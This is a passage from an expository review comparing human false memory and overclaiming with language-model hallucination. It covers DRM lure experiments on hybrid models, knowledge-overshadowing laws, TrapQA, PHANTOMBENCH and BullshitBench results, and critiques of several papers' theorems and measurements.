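*The Price of Meaning* also offers a proof that, under certain conditions, a memory of this kind must accept the lure. Let φ(x) be the vector for a word x and w the vector for the query. The score is their inner product, and the system accepts x if the score reaches a threshold τ:

f(x) = w · φ(x), accept if f(x) ≥ τ

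The main assumption is that the lure c lies close to a weighted average of the list words x₁, x₂ and so on:

φ(c) = Σ aᵢ φ(xᵢ) + ε

The weights aᵢ are zero or more and add up to 1. The error ε is the difference between the lure's vector and that average, and its length is at most δ. Taking the inner product of both sides with w gives the lure's score:

f(c) = Σ aᵢ f(xᵢ) + w · ε

Suppose that every list word passes the threshold with a margin of at least m, so that each scores τ + m or more. A weighted average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so the first term is also at least τ + m. If w has a length of at most 1, the second term can lower the score by no more than δ. Therefore:

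f(c) ≥ τ + m − δ

For example, suppose the threshold is 0.80, the margin is 0.06 and the deviation is 0.02. The list words all score at least 0.86, and the lure scores at least 0.80 + 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.84, so it exceeds the threshold by at least 0.04.

Raising the threshold can exclude the lure. At 0.85, every list word in the example still passes, but a lure that scores 0.84 does not. This is consistent with the theorem because the margin is now only 0.01, smaller than the deviation. The theorem rules out every threshold only if the deviation is zero, meaning the lure is an exact average of the list words. The paper's broader "no-escape" theorem states that adjusting the threshold can't eliminate false recall whenever the deviation is smaller than the margin, which is more than the proof supports.

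An exact average is also impossible with cosine similarity, the score used for the database. Cosine similarity treats every vector as having length 1, and an average of different vectors of length 1 is always shorter than 1. Lures can still be hard to exclude in practice, since a lure near the middle of a cluster can score higher than some of the list words. The theorem doesn't determine whether a particular lure can be excluded, so that has to be measured.

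The paper's measurements also seem inconsistent. The paper reports that the deviation was smaller than the margin for all 24 lures. If that were true at the threshold used in the test, the theorem would require all 24 to pass, but only 14 did. The researchers must have measured the margin at a different threshold or in a different way.

The theorem also assumes that one query vector scores every word. The experiment fits this assumption because it used "centroid similarity", which compares each word with the average of the list. A database could instead compare the test word with each stored word separately. *Bed* would then match its own stored vector perfectly, while *sleep* would match nothing perfectly, so a similarity threshold just below 1 would separate them.

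The paper's theorem excludes systems that keep an exact record of what they stored. A language model with the list in its context has such a record, so the theorem doesn't predict that it will accept the lure. Qwen2.5-7B rejected the lures for all 24 lists, although the paper reports that they lay close to the list words in the model's internal activity.

### Erasing the exact record

Some newer language models, called hybrid models, keep two records of what they read, so researchers can remove one and test the other. The attention layers use a key-value cache, which holds a separate entry for every token, and can look up any entry later. The recurrent layers keep only a fixed-size state, which they update with each new token, so they have to compress the text.

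In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had hybrid models read DRM lists of eight to ten words. They then erased either the attention cache or the recurrent state and asked whether the exact word *sleep* was in the list. The models processed the question normally, so the erasure affected only what they retained from the list. The two main models usually answered no when they kept only the attention cache, but often answered yes when they kept only the recurrent state.

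The appendix gives results for six models, along with two controls: unrelated words missing from the list and target words on it. With both records intact, every model rejected every lure and recognised at least 97% of the words on the lists. The next table shows how often the models answered yes after losing one record.

| Model | Recurrent state only: lures | Unrelated | On the list | Attention cache only: lures | Unrelated | On the list |
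|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 93% | 1% | 0% | 86% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 48% | 29% | 20% | 100% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 72% | 5% | 1% | 71% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 99% | 60% | 56% | 100% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 100% | 32% | 11% | 86% |

With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-9B produced almost the same pattern as Roediger and McDermott's students. It easily distinguished list words from unrelated ones, but its sensitivity (d′) between list words and lures was only about 0.25. A general tendency to say yes can't explain this result, because the model rejected 99% of the unrelated words.

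The separation is less clear in some other models. Qwen3.5-27B accepted 29% of lures in both conditions, though for different reasons. With only the attention cache, it also accepted 20% of unrelated words, so much of the problem was a bias towards answering yes. With only the recurrent state, it rejected nearly all unrelated words but recognised just 48% of the words on the list. Falcon-H1-7B with only its attention cache accepted lures and unrelated words about equally often. The results for the two largest models are also less precise because they come from a single run of 100 items per condition.

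In other tests in the study, the models used only the recurrent state. They almost never retrieved a particular value from a small dictionary or the word at a given position in a list, but they often still followed an earlier instruction to answer in French or another language. The state seems to keep the general character of the text and lose its exact contents.

This result fits what fuzzy-trace theory predicts for a system with only gist. But spreading activation could also explain it if each list word adds a little evidence for *sleep* to the recurrent state. Comparing pairs of lists such as *army* and *black*, which differ in gist but have almost the same backward strength, could help distinguish the two explanations.

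The experiment helps explain why ordinary models reject lures. *The Price of Meaning* attributes their success to explicit reasoning, but when Afendulev and colleagues prevented the reasoning models from writing out any reasoning, the complete models still rejected every lure. In the two smaller Qwen models, the attention cache alone was enough, so a model that can look up the original words may not need to reason about them.

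The main objection is that erasing one record may itself cause some of the errors. The model updates both records together throughout training, so it has never worked with only one. The attention-only results give reason to take this seriously, since Qwen3.5-4B recognised only 71% of the listed words even though it still had an entry for each.

Afendulev and colleagues respond with a second experiment in which neither record was empty. A model read two texts, each containing a small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a certain language. They then combined the attention cache from one text with the recurrent state from the other. In the two main models, at least 99% of answers gave the dictionary value from the text that supplied the cache, in the language requested by the text that supplied the state.

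This is good evidence that the two records do different jobs, but the researchers did not repeat the test with DRM lists. They could combine the attention cache from an unrelated list with the recurrent state from the *sleep* list, then ask whether *sleep* was on the list. If the model said yes, disruption from an empty cache could not explain the answer.

### Words made from parts of other words

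Afendulev and colleagues also tested for the kind of error that Reinitz and colleagues found with recombined faces and syllables. They might ask, for example, whether a list containing *sunflower* and *moonlight* contained *sunlight*. For comparison, other lists contained only one part of the tested word, neither part, or the word itself.

The complete models almost never accepted the recombined words. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of them. It accepted 18% of words when only the first part had appeared on the list, 5% when only the second part had, and 10% when neither had. Having both parts on the list therefore raised acceptance by more than the sum of the separate effects. Reinitz and colleagues found a similar pattern in people tested on faces.

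The effect was weaker than the one for DRM lures, and it did not appear in every model. Qwen3.5-27B accepted 52% of recombined words, but it also accepted 50% or more of words with only one part on the list. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 75% of recombined words and 68% of words with neither part on the list, so it was mostly accepting words regardless of whether their parts had appeared. The models also often failed to recognise compound words that were on the list. Qwen3.5-4B accepted 53% of them and Qwen3.5-9B only 27%, which suggests that the recurrent state had lost much of the information about the words, along with how their parts fitted together.

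### When the studied text is in the weights

Researchers can put a model in the position of a person taking a DRM test by training it on the material and then testing it without the material in its context. Orhan (2023) did this in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, using 19 models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters.

Orhan trained each model on 600 sentences from recent blog posts, one to three times each. He then paired every studied sentence with a new one and counted the answer as correct if the model gave the studied sentence a higher probability. In one experiment, the new sentence was a paraphrase of the studied one. In another, it differed only by one synonym, such as *duty* in place of *obligation*. A model that had learned only the meaning of the sentences should have had trouble with both experiments.

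Most models were highly accurate after seeing the sentences once, even with the synonyms, and all were nearly perfect after seeing them two or three times. So training can leave a trace of the exact wording in a model's weights. This trace was fairly durable when one model continued training on news articles. Its ability to complete the studied sentences fell sharply within about ten updates, but its ability to recognise them declined much less.

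The synonym test is still easier than a DRM test, because the model only had to favour the studied sentence over its partner, and never had to decide whether the partner was new. Suppose training raises the familiarity of a studied sentence from 10 to 15 and that of its partner from 10 to 14. A model that compares the two will pick the studied sentence, but in a yes-or-no test with a criterion of 12 it would accept both. A model could therefore score almost perfectly on the synonym test and still give many false alarms on a yes-or-no test.

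The materials also differed from DRM lists, in which many words are associated with one missing word, the lure. A closer test would be to train a model on several DRM lists, then ask it, in a new conversation without the lists, about the lures, the list words and unrelated words one at a time. Recording the probability of "yes" for each word would show whether the lures had become more familiar, even if the model answered "no" to all of them.

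## Do strong associations cause wrong answers from a model's training?

When a model answers from its training, a wrong answer close to the right one could come from a strong association or from a guess about something the model hasn't learned. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by tracing errors to particular words in the question, checking whether the model has learned the relevant facts, and controlling its training data.

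### Tracing an error to words in the question

When the open model OLMo-7B completed a text about a successful singer born in New York, it named singers born elsewhere. Adding a sentence that said the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made the model more likely to name Elton John, who wrote songs for the film. In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations like this one arise when a fragment of the prompt is more strongly associated with a wrong answer than any fragment is with the right one.

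A fragment, in their sense, is any set of tokens from the prompt in their original order, with or without gaps. They define its association with an output as:

Ψ(output, fragment) = log [P(output | fragment in the prompt) / P(output)]

For example, if a name appears in 1% of all answers but in 20% of answers to prompts that contain the fragment, the ratio is 20 and Ψ is about 3.0. A value of 0 means the fragment makes no difference. Unlike backward associative strength, Ψ adjusts for how common the output is overall.

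If the fragments act independently, their associations add up, much like the backward strengths of the words on a DRM list. But the fragments probably don't act independently, because they overlap. "Lion", "King" and "Lion King" would count separately, although the prompt mentions the film once.

The theory also covers cases in which the model picks almost at random because neither the right answer nor the wrong one has a strong association. This is the rival explanation, missing knowledge, restated in terms of association. Because the theory fits both kinds of error, it doesn't show which kind is common.

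The tracing method is more informative. To find the fragment of a prompt behind an error, Sun and colleagues make 512 altered copies of the prompt, randomly replacing some tokens with ones that the model represents similarly, such as "died" for "born". They run the model on the copies and calculate how strongly each original token is associated with the false answer. They keep the 20 tokens with the strongest association, add one more token to each, keep the 20 strongest combinations, and repeat.

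They then tested the fragments in new prompts, filling the gaps with random tokens or with text from other language models. When the fragment made up half of the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the false answer again 46.5% of the time, and OLMo-7B did so 42.5% of the time. With fragments chosen by the best existing methods, the rates were 19.8% and 27.5%. The comparison favours the new method because it searches for fragments that often produce the false answer, which is also what the test measures. Still, an error that recurs this often does not depend on the exact wording of the question.

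In one case, GPT-4o received a link to a scientific paper but summarised a different, famous paper about a training method called Adam. The fragment associated with this error was most of the web address. GPT-4o also named the Adam paper when a similar address followed a string of random tokens or a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

These experiments show that part of a prompt can trigger an error. To investigate how training created the trigger, Sun and colleagues searched OLMo's training text, about 400 million documents. For each fragment, they calculated what share of the documents containing it also contained the false answer. This share correlated at 0.72 with how often the fragment reproduced the error. But neither measure adjusts for how common an answer is, so a common word or number could score highly on both without any particular association with the fragment.

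### When a frequent fact crowds out a rare one

When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a language model answered "Kim Jong Un". In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute this error to "North Korea" overshadowing "singer". They define knowledge overshadowing in terms of two groups of training statements that share most of their words but lead to different answers. When asked about the rarer group, the model gives the answer from the more common one.

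In one of their datasets, five statements about events give the location as Dubai and one gives it as Istanbul. If the model answers "Dubai" to the Istanbul question, the common answer has overshadowed the rare one. The relative hallucination rate, R, is the rate of this error divided by the rate at which the model correctly answers "Dubai" to the Dubai questions. If those rates are 45% and 90%, R is 0.5.

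To measure what affects R, they trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens, which rules out interference from other knowledge. They varied three things:

- **Popularity (P)** is the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones, from 2 to 100.
- **Length (L)** is the number of shared and distinctive tokens divided by the number of distinctive ones. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has six shared words and one distinctive word, *singer*, so L is 7.
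- **Size (S)** is the model's number of parameters, from 160 million to 13 billion.

R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each. For popularity, the proposed law is:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

where α and P_c are constants fitted to the data. Raising the ratio from 2 to 20 therefore adds as much to R as raising it from 5 to 50. The law can only hold over a limited range, since it gives a negative rate when P is below P_c and a rate that grows without limit when P is very large. Within the range they tested, it worked well. Zhang and colleagues used the law to predict error rates for models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary language, and the predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the true rate.

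An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), also found higher hallucination rates in larger models. Both papers used models trained on small, deliberately unbalanced datasets, so their results don't show that larger models make more errors overall.

These experiments control the training data, so they show that the balance of facts affects which wrong answer the model gives. They are weaker evidence that the common fact displaced the rare one. Suppose a model never stores the Istanbul fact and guesses in proportion to the training data. It would answer "Dubai" 67% of the time at a ratio of 2 to 1 and 99% of the time at 100 to 1, so R would rise even though the common fact had displaced nothing.

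The evidence from ordinary training text is thinner. Zhang and colleagues asked OLMo-7B to name outstanding female AI scientists, and it included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones. By that count, the model had no knowledge of female AI scientists for the mentions of men to overshadow. This was one of five examples, too few to test the law.

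### Errors despite knowing the facts

Hu and colleagues address missing knowledge more directly with questions about scientists, which form half of a benchmark called TrapQA. They collected the profiles of 9,090 scientists, removed the names, and used an embedding model to find the pairs with the most similar careers. Gemini then wrote a question for each pair, in which one fact rules out the wrong scientist.

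GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort correctly answered separate yes-or-no questions about the decisive fact for both scientists in 2,546 cases. When given only the scientists' names, it still chose the wrong one in 159 of those cases (6.2%).

Some of those correct answers must have been lucky. Suppose a model can recall the fact about one scientist but has to guess the other, with a 50% chance of being right. It should get both facts right about as often as it gets only one right, and it should be equally likely to choose the wrong scientist in either case. GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist 133 times when it got exactly one fact right, so lucky guesses could account for about 133 of the 159 errors, leaving 26. The table makes the same correction for every configuration.

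| Model | Reasoning | Wrong choice, both facts right | Wrong choice, one fact right | Errors left after allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 424 of 2,233 (19.0%) | 266 of 667 (39.9%) | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 66 of 2,523 (2.6%) | 107 of 386 (27.7%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 600 of 1,741 (34.5%) | 468 of 1,133 (41.3%) | 132 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 140 of 2,319 (6.0%) | 152 of 562 (27.0%) | 0 |
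| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 57 of 2,841 (2.0%) | 16 of 84 (19.0%) | 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 74 of 2,859 (2.6%) | 18 of 66 (27.3%) | 56 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 198 of 2,502 (7.9%) | 134 of 394 (34.0%) | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 159 of 2,546 (6.2%) | 133 of 362 (36.7%) | 26 |

The correction is rough. A model that is unsure of both facts and says "yes" to each will always get exactly one right, because one correct answer is "yes" and the other is "no". This produces no lucky pairs, so the correction would remove too many errors. If the model makes educated guesses, which are right more than half the time, the correction would remove too few. Even so, luck is unlikely to explain all the errors that Claude and DeepSeek made with little or no reasoning, though it might explain all those they made with more reasoning.

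All eight configurations missed the same ten questions, five of which depended on where a scientist had studied. A shared association could explain this, but so could gaps in the profiles that the researchers used to decide the right answers. GPT-5.2 also got 11.4% wrong on a similar set of 1,500 questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, so the errors are not limited to scientists.

### A theorem about frequency

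Hu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why a model would choose the wrong scientist. In their theory, a model follows "paths", each of which combines a cue in the prompt (k) with a task or relation that the model has learned to connect with it (t). Each path has a prior, π(k, t), based on how often the cue and the task appeared together in training. Writing k_s and t_s for the path to the tempting wrong answer and k* and t* for the path to the right one, the theorem says roughly:

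P(wrong answer | prompt) / P(right answer | prompt) ≳ π(k_s, t_s) / π(k*, t*)

If the tempting pair was 20 times as common in training as the correct pair, the model should favour the wrong answer by at least about 20 to 1. This assumes that the tempting path gives its answer at least as confidently as the correct path gives the right one.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two paths. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a prompt are the prior odds multiplied by how much better the prompt fits one path than the other. If the decisive fact fits the correct path 50 times better, the odds in favour of the wrong answer fall from 20 to 20/50 = 0.4, and the right answer becomes the more likely one. The theorem sets this second factor to 1, so it assumes that the model ignores the decisive fact when it is supposed to explain why the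 model does so.

Hu and colleagues say that the assumption suits candidates that rarely appear together in training text. They also give a version in which the prompt can multiply or divide each path's weight by up to a factor B. The tempting paths are then certain to dominate only if their combined prior is more than B² times as large, so if B is 10, they must be more than 100 times as common. This version is more realistic, but the researchers measured neither B nor the frequencies for the models they tested.

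If frequent names have an advantage, models should make more errors when the wrong scientist is the more famous one. Hu and colleagues measured fame by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page, and found the opposite in all eight configurations. GPT-5.2 at high effort chose wrongly 8.2% of the time when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% of the time otherwise. They conclude that the harmful associations must be specific, such as between a person and a prize. A simpler explanation is that models have learned more about famous people and can rule them out more easily. In that case, missing knowledge would cause some of the errors.

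### Everyday choices built from human associations

The other half of TrapQA uses everyday situations instead of facts about people. One of the examples behind it asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance makes walking seem right, but the car has to be there to be washed.

Hu and colleagues built 500 questions of this kind from Small World of Words, a database of the first words people think of in response to more than 12,000 cue words. They picked strong associations and had GPT write situations in which the association suggests the wrong one of two actions. Gemini chose the wrong action in 3.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 8.8%, Claude in 16.2% and DeepSeek without reasoning in 36.4%.

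Because these questions begin with human word associations, they resemble DRM lists more than the scientist questions do. In people, stronger backward associations lead to more errors, but the researchers do not report whether stronger associations did the same in models. They also did not compare these questions with similar ones that lacked a tempting association. Many of the situations involve practical procedures, such as testing the brakes on a trailer, and a model could get those wrong just because it fails to infer that the trailer must be there.

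### Do near neighbours or popularity explain the errors?

If associations compete, facts with many similar neighbours should be harder to recall. *The Price of Meaning* reports this pattern for Qwen2.5-7B on PopQA, a set of 14,267 short questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. The researchers counted how many Wikipedia sentences were close in meaning to each question.

| Similar sentences | Accuracy |
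|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 | 100% |
| 50 to 200 | 25.7% |
| 200 to 500 | 17.0% |
| More than 1,000 | 11.3% |

The paper describes this as interference from similar facts in the model's training text. But the researchers counted neighbours in a separate Wikipedia sample, listed as 20,000 sentences, rather than in Qwen's training text. They also counted any sentence with a similarity above 0.4 as a neighbour. When they ran DRM lists through the same embedding model, they needed a threshold above 0.8 to exclude every unrelated word. Word and sentence similarities are not directly comparable, but many of these neighbours may have had little to do with the question.

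Popularity could explain the fall in accuracy if questions with many neighbours tend to be about obscure subjects, which models know less about. It could also hide some interference if famous subjects have more neighbours but models know them better. The paper doesn't control for popularity, so we can't tell which is true. It also doesn't control for the type of question. Questions about someone's occupation may match far more sentences than questions about a country's capital, and may also be harder to answer. The perfect score in the first row is odd for such a small model. It may come from very few questions, but the paper doesn't give the number in each group.

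Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) measured a related effect more carefully in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*. They gave models a prompt listing half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether a particular member was on the list. When the member was missing, Mistral and SOLAR gave "absent" a lower probability if people consider that member typical of the category. The other four models showed no significant relationship. So what some models learned about a category in training can make them less sure that a typical member is missing, even when they answer correctly.

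### Changing what the model learns

The findings on OLMo's training text and the fall in PopQA accuracy are both correlational, because nobody changed the associations to see whether the errors changed. Sun and colleagues changed the prompts and showed that certain words cause certain errors, but they didn't show why. To test whether an association learned in training causes errors, researchers have to change the training.

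In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a university and an employer. They linked surnames to particular attributes, much as a surname ending in *-kov* suggests a Russian birthplace. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. For every value of ρ, the researchers trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 differently worded texts about each of 10,000 of these people.

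As ρ increased, the models correctly recalled fewer facts about people in their training data. They also answered "I don't know" less often when asked about unfamiliar people, even though the researchers had trained them to give that answer. Larger models were no less affected. The answers about unfamiliar people are ambiguous evidence, because it is reasonable to guess someone's employer from their surname when the surname predicts it correctly 90% of the time.

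The loss of recall is more telling because a lack of exposure can't explain it. The models had just as many chances to learn each fact as before. Guessing is also an unlikely explanation, because guesses based on surnames should become more accurate as ρ rises, provided the people in the test follow the same pattern as the rest. The surname association must have stopped the models from either storing the individual facts or retrieving them.

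Another intervention suggests that associations and facts are partly separate inside a model. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on ordinary narrative text tend to learn which words occur together instead of the facts the text states. The two kinds of learning affect different layers. Resetting the upper layers, which held the word co-occurrences, made the models better at learning facts they could use in reasoning.

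Experimental evidence supports the claim that strong associations cause wrong answers in small or specially trained models, mostly with invented facts. The evidence for the large models that people use is still indirect. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5 and other large models on real questions, using shared Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for association strength, but they studied how confident the models were, not whether the associations caused the errors. None of these studies removed a real association, such as the one between a scientist and a prize, from a large model's training text to see whether the error went away.

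## Why do people and models claim to know things that do not exist?

Every question in the last section had a right answer that the model missed. When a question is about an invented term, the only correct response is to say that one doesn't know the term or that it doesn't exist. Psychologists use the word "overclaiming" for a person's claim to know something that doesn't exist. The closest equivalent in a language model is a confident explanation of a term that researchers made up.

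### The overclaiming questionnaire

In 1972, two market researchers asked consumers how familiar they were with things that did not exist. Counting only claims about invented items has a drawback, because people who claim many of them also tend to claim many real ones, and some of those people do know a lot. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) addresses this by mixing real and invented items. Its questionnaire has 150 items in ten categories, such as historical names, physical sciences and consumer products. Each category has 12 real items and three plausible invented ones. People rate their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well").

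Claiming a real item counts as a hit and claiming an invented one as a false alarm, so d′ measures how well a person can tell them apart. A second score measures how readily the person claims to know anything at all:

bias = ½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Suppose Anna claims to know 60% of the real items and 10% of the invented ones, while Ben claims to know 80% and 24%. Both have a d′ of about 1.5, so Ben knows no more than Anna. But Anna's bias is −0.51 and Ben's is 0.07, so Ben is much more willing to say he knows something.

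In the first study, 137 students claimed at least slight familiarity with an average of 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. Those averages give a d′ of only about 0.5. Students who were better at telling the items apart scored higher on an IQ test. Students with a higher bias scored higher on narcissism and on self-deception, a scale that measures people's sincere but flattering beliefs about themselves. Bias had no significant relation to impression management, a scale that measures deliberate attempts to look good to others.

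Bias also depends on circumstances. In a study of 239 students, Paulhus and colleagues warned some that certain items did not exist and told the others only that certain items were very difficult. The warned students had a lower bias. In another experiment, 76 students first answered honestly and then tried to make as positive an impression as possible. Their bias rose, even though their answers were anonymous and they knew that some items were fake.

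The link with personality is less certain. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* reports no relationship between overclaiming and the "dark triad", a group of traits that includes narcissism. It also reports a medium-sized correlation with confidence, and suggests that a feeling of knowing may underlie both.

### Feeling like an expert

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, investigated where that feeling comes from. They first asked 100 people to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which were invented: *pre-rated stocks*, *fixed-rate deduction* and *annualized credit*. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, regardless of how much they actually knew.

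In the second study, people who thought they knew a lot about biology overclaimed in biology, and the same was true of other subjects, such as philosophy and literature. General self-confidence alone therefore did not explain the overclaiming.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, the 49 people in the third study were warned that some of the terms were made up. They became more cautious, but those who considered themselves experts still claimed to know more of the fake terms, such as *meta-toxins* and *bio-sexual*. Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, points out that the warning gave anyone who wanted to show off a reason to spot the fakes. The self-described experts still claimed to know them, which suggests they sincerely felt they did. With only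 49 people, though, the study could easily have missed a modest weakening of the link between self-rated expertise and false claims of knowledge.

The fourth study changed how expert people felt. Some took an easy quiz about famous American cities, some took a hard one about obscure places, and some took no quiz. People who took the easy quiz rated their knowledge of geography higher. They were also more likely to claim knowledge of places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon. Since the researchers assigned people to the quizzes at random, feeling knowledgeable must have caused some of the overclaiming. Being knowledgeable seems to have the opposite effect, as Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) report in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*

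### Why an invented term can feel familiar

According to the cue-familiarity account, people often judge whether they know something by how familiar the question feels, without first retrieving what they know. An invented term can feel familiar because its parts are familiar. Fradera explains that anyone who has learned words like *metabolic*, *retrograde* and *complex* may feel they have seen *meta-toxin* and *retroplex* before.

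This is similar to the false-fame effect, in which students who had read the name Sebastian Weisdorf later mistook its familiarity for fame. But those students had read the whole name, whereas only the parts of *meta-toxin* are familiar. In experiments by Reinitz and colleagues, people likewise falsely recognised recombined syllables.

However, familiar parts can't explain the quiz result, because all three groups rated the same place names. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found something similar in seven later studies, summarised in the newsletter of the journal OBHDP (2025). People claimed more knowledge of invented financial terms, such as *reversed index*, when the list also contained well-known terms like *bond* and *debt* than when it contained obscure ones like *hurdle rate*. Recognising the real terms led them to conclude that they knew about finance, and so probably knew the invented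 terms too.

People may overclaim either because the term itself feels familiar or because they know the subject and infer that they must know the term. The quiz and the lists are good evidence for the inference. They provide little evidence about the familiarity of word parts, because they changed what people believed about themselves but not the invented terms.

### More than 60,000 invented concepts

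*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested language models on made-up concepts built from familiar parts. The researchers made new terms by blending words and swapping the result into a real term. For example, they blended *enteric* and *macromolecule* into *entermolecule*, which turned *nuclear chemistry* into *entermolecule chemistry*. They made names of events, works and places by joining a common pattern to a more specific phrase, as in *Battle for Wagner*. They then discarded anything that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. This left 62,411 concepts, of which 36,901 were terms and 25,510 were named entities.

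The researchers asked 23 models about these concepts. Some questions asked whether a concept existed, while others asked what it meant, when it began or where it happened. Another model judged whether each response abstained, for instance by saying the concept was unknown. Any other response counted as a hallucination.

Six widely used open models answered all the questions. On average, they treated the concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The table shows results for some of the models on smaller samples.

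| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Entities: does it exist? | Entities: what does it mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 4.0% | 15.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 47.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 3.9% | 57.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 14.2% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 8.7% | 18.9% |
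| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 9.0% | 30.8% |

When asked directly whether a nonexistent concept existed, GPT-OSS almost always answered no, but when asked what the concept meant, it often gave an explanation. In these cases the model has some information that the concept is not real but doesn't use it when asked for the meaning. This resembles the false premises in the study by Sathyanathan and colleagues. Larger models and models specialised in medicine or law were not reliably better.

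Some of the answers counted as hallucinations are less serious than they sound. The invented term *levamisole dermatitis*, for example, combines the names of a real drug and a real skin condition. A model that explains it as a skin reaction to the drug has made a sensible inference from the words, but the benchmark would count this as an error. A model may also read an invented term as a misspelling and explain the real one. The filter also missed some existing concepts, but this is a smaller problem. A web search flagged 4.6% of a sample as real, and removing those concepts did not change the findings.

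The hallucination rate also measures only false alarms, so a model that declined every question would get a perfect score. Paulhus and colleagues included real items for this reason, and Jung and Gonen also asked about common real concepts. Most models abstained much more often on the invented concepts, but those that did best on these also tended to abstain more on real ones. Some of their success may come from a general tendency to abstain, which the questionnaire would count as bias, more than from knowing what exists.

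Models treated invented concepts much like rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, abstention rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those for rare concepts, but only at 0.31 with those for common ones. One would expect this if abstention depends on how familiar a concept is, since obscure real terms and made-up ones are both unfamiliar.

Even responses that correctly abstained sometimes contained made-up information about something else. Jung and Gonen found it in 11 of the 64 they read. When asked about a nonexistent "Delta Air train crash", for example, Qwen 3 8B replied that it knew of no such event, then described a Delta plane supposedly delayed by a train derailment.

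Models can become more reluctant to affirm true statements when a question is surrounded by unfamiliar names. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 100 statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and then asked whether a true statement was correct. The models often stopped calling it true, and this generally happened more than after statements about well-known fiction. People also claim less knowledge when a list is full of obscure terms. But the models could answer "neither true nor false", and 100 nonsensical statements may have made this seem like the expected reply.

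### Nonsense questions and shared inventions

BullshitBench, a test created by Peter Gostev, combines real terms into questions that make no sense. The second version has 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Arena, a platform that compares AI models, reports results for 88 configurations of more than 80 models. Three models grade each response according to whether it clearly rejects the question, partly recognises the problem or answers as if the question were valid.

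Clear rejections ranged from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring highest. The best models from other companies were Qwen 3.5 at 78% and a version of Grok 4.20 at 67%. GPT-5.4 scored 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%, down from 48% for Gemini 3 Pro. All of these models now have successors. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it made the results worse in several model families. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they get, so they put the extra effort into constructing an answer.

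Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three graders, which could have raised its score. But the graders agreed about 80% of the time, and bias in one of them is unlikely to explain a lead of more than 40 points over GPT-5.4. The large differences between companies' models suggest that training strongly influences whether a model challenges a nonsensical question.

When models invent answers, they often invent the same ones. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Imagination*, had one model write a multiple-choice question about a made-up concept, such as the "Peterson interaction" in physics, and mark one of four options as correct. Another model then answered the question in a new conversation. Across 13 models from four families, the answering model chose the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a second version, the first model wrote a paragraph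 about the concept before writing the question. The answering model was not given the paragraph, yet it chose the marked option 86% of the time.

Some of the options contained clues. In the second version, the "correct" option was usually the longest. But such clues don't fully explain the results, because the researchers guessed the answers to 340 questions themselves and got only 35% right in the first version and 55% in the second. The models probably hadn't memorised the answers either, since searches for more than 90% of the concepts found nothing relevant. Zhou and colleagues think that models trained on similar text learn to extend it in similar ways. If so, a second model's agreement is weak evidence that an answer is true.

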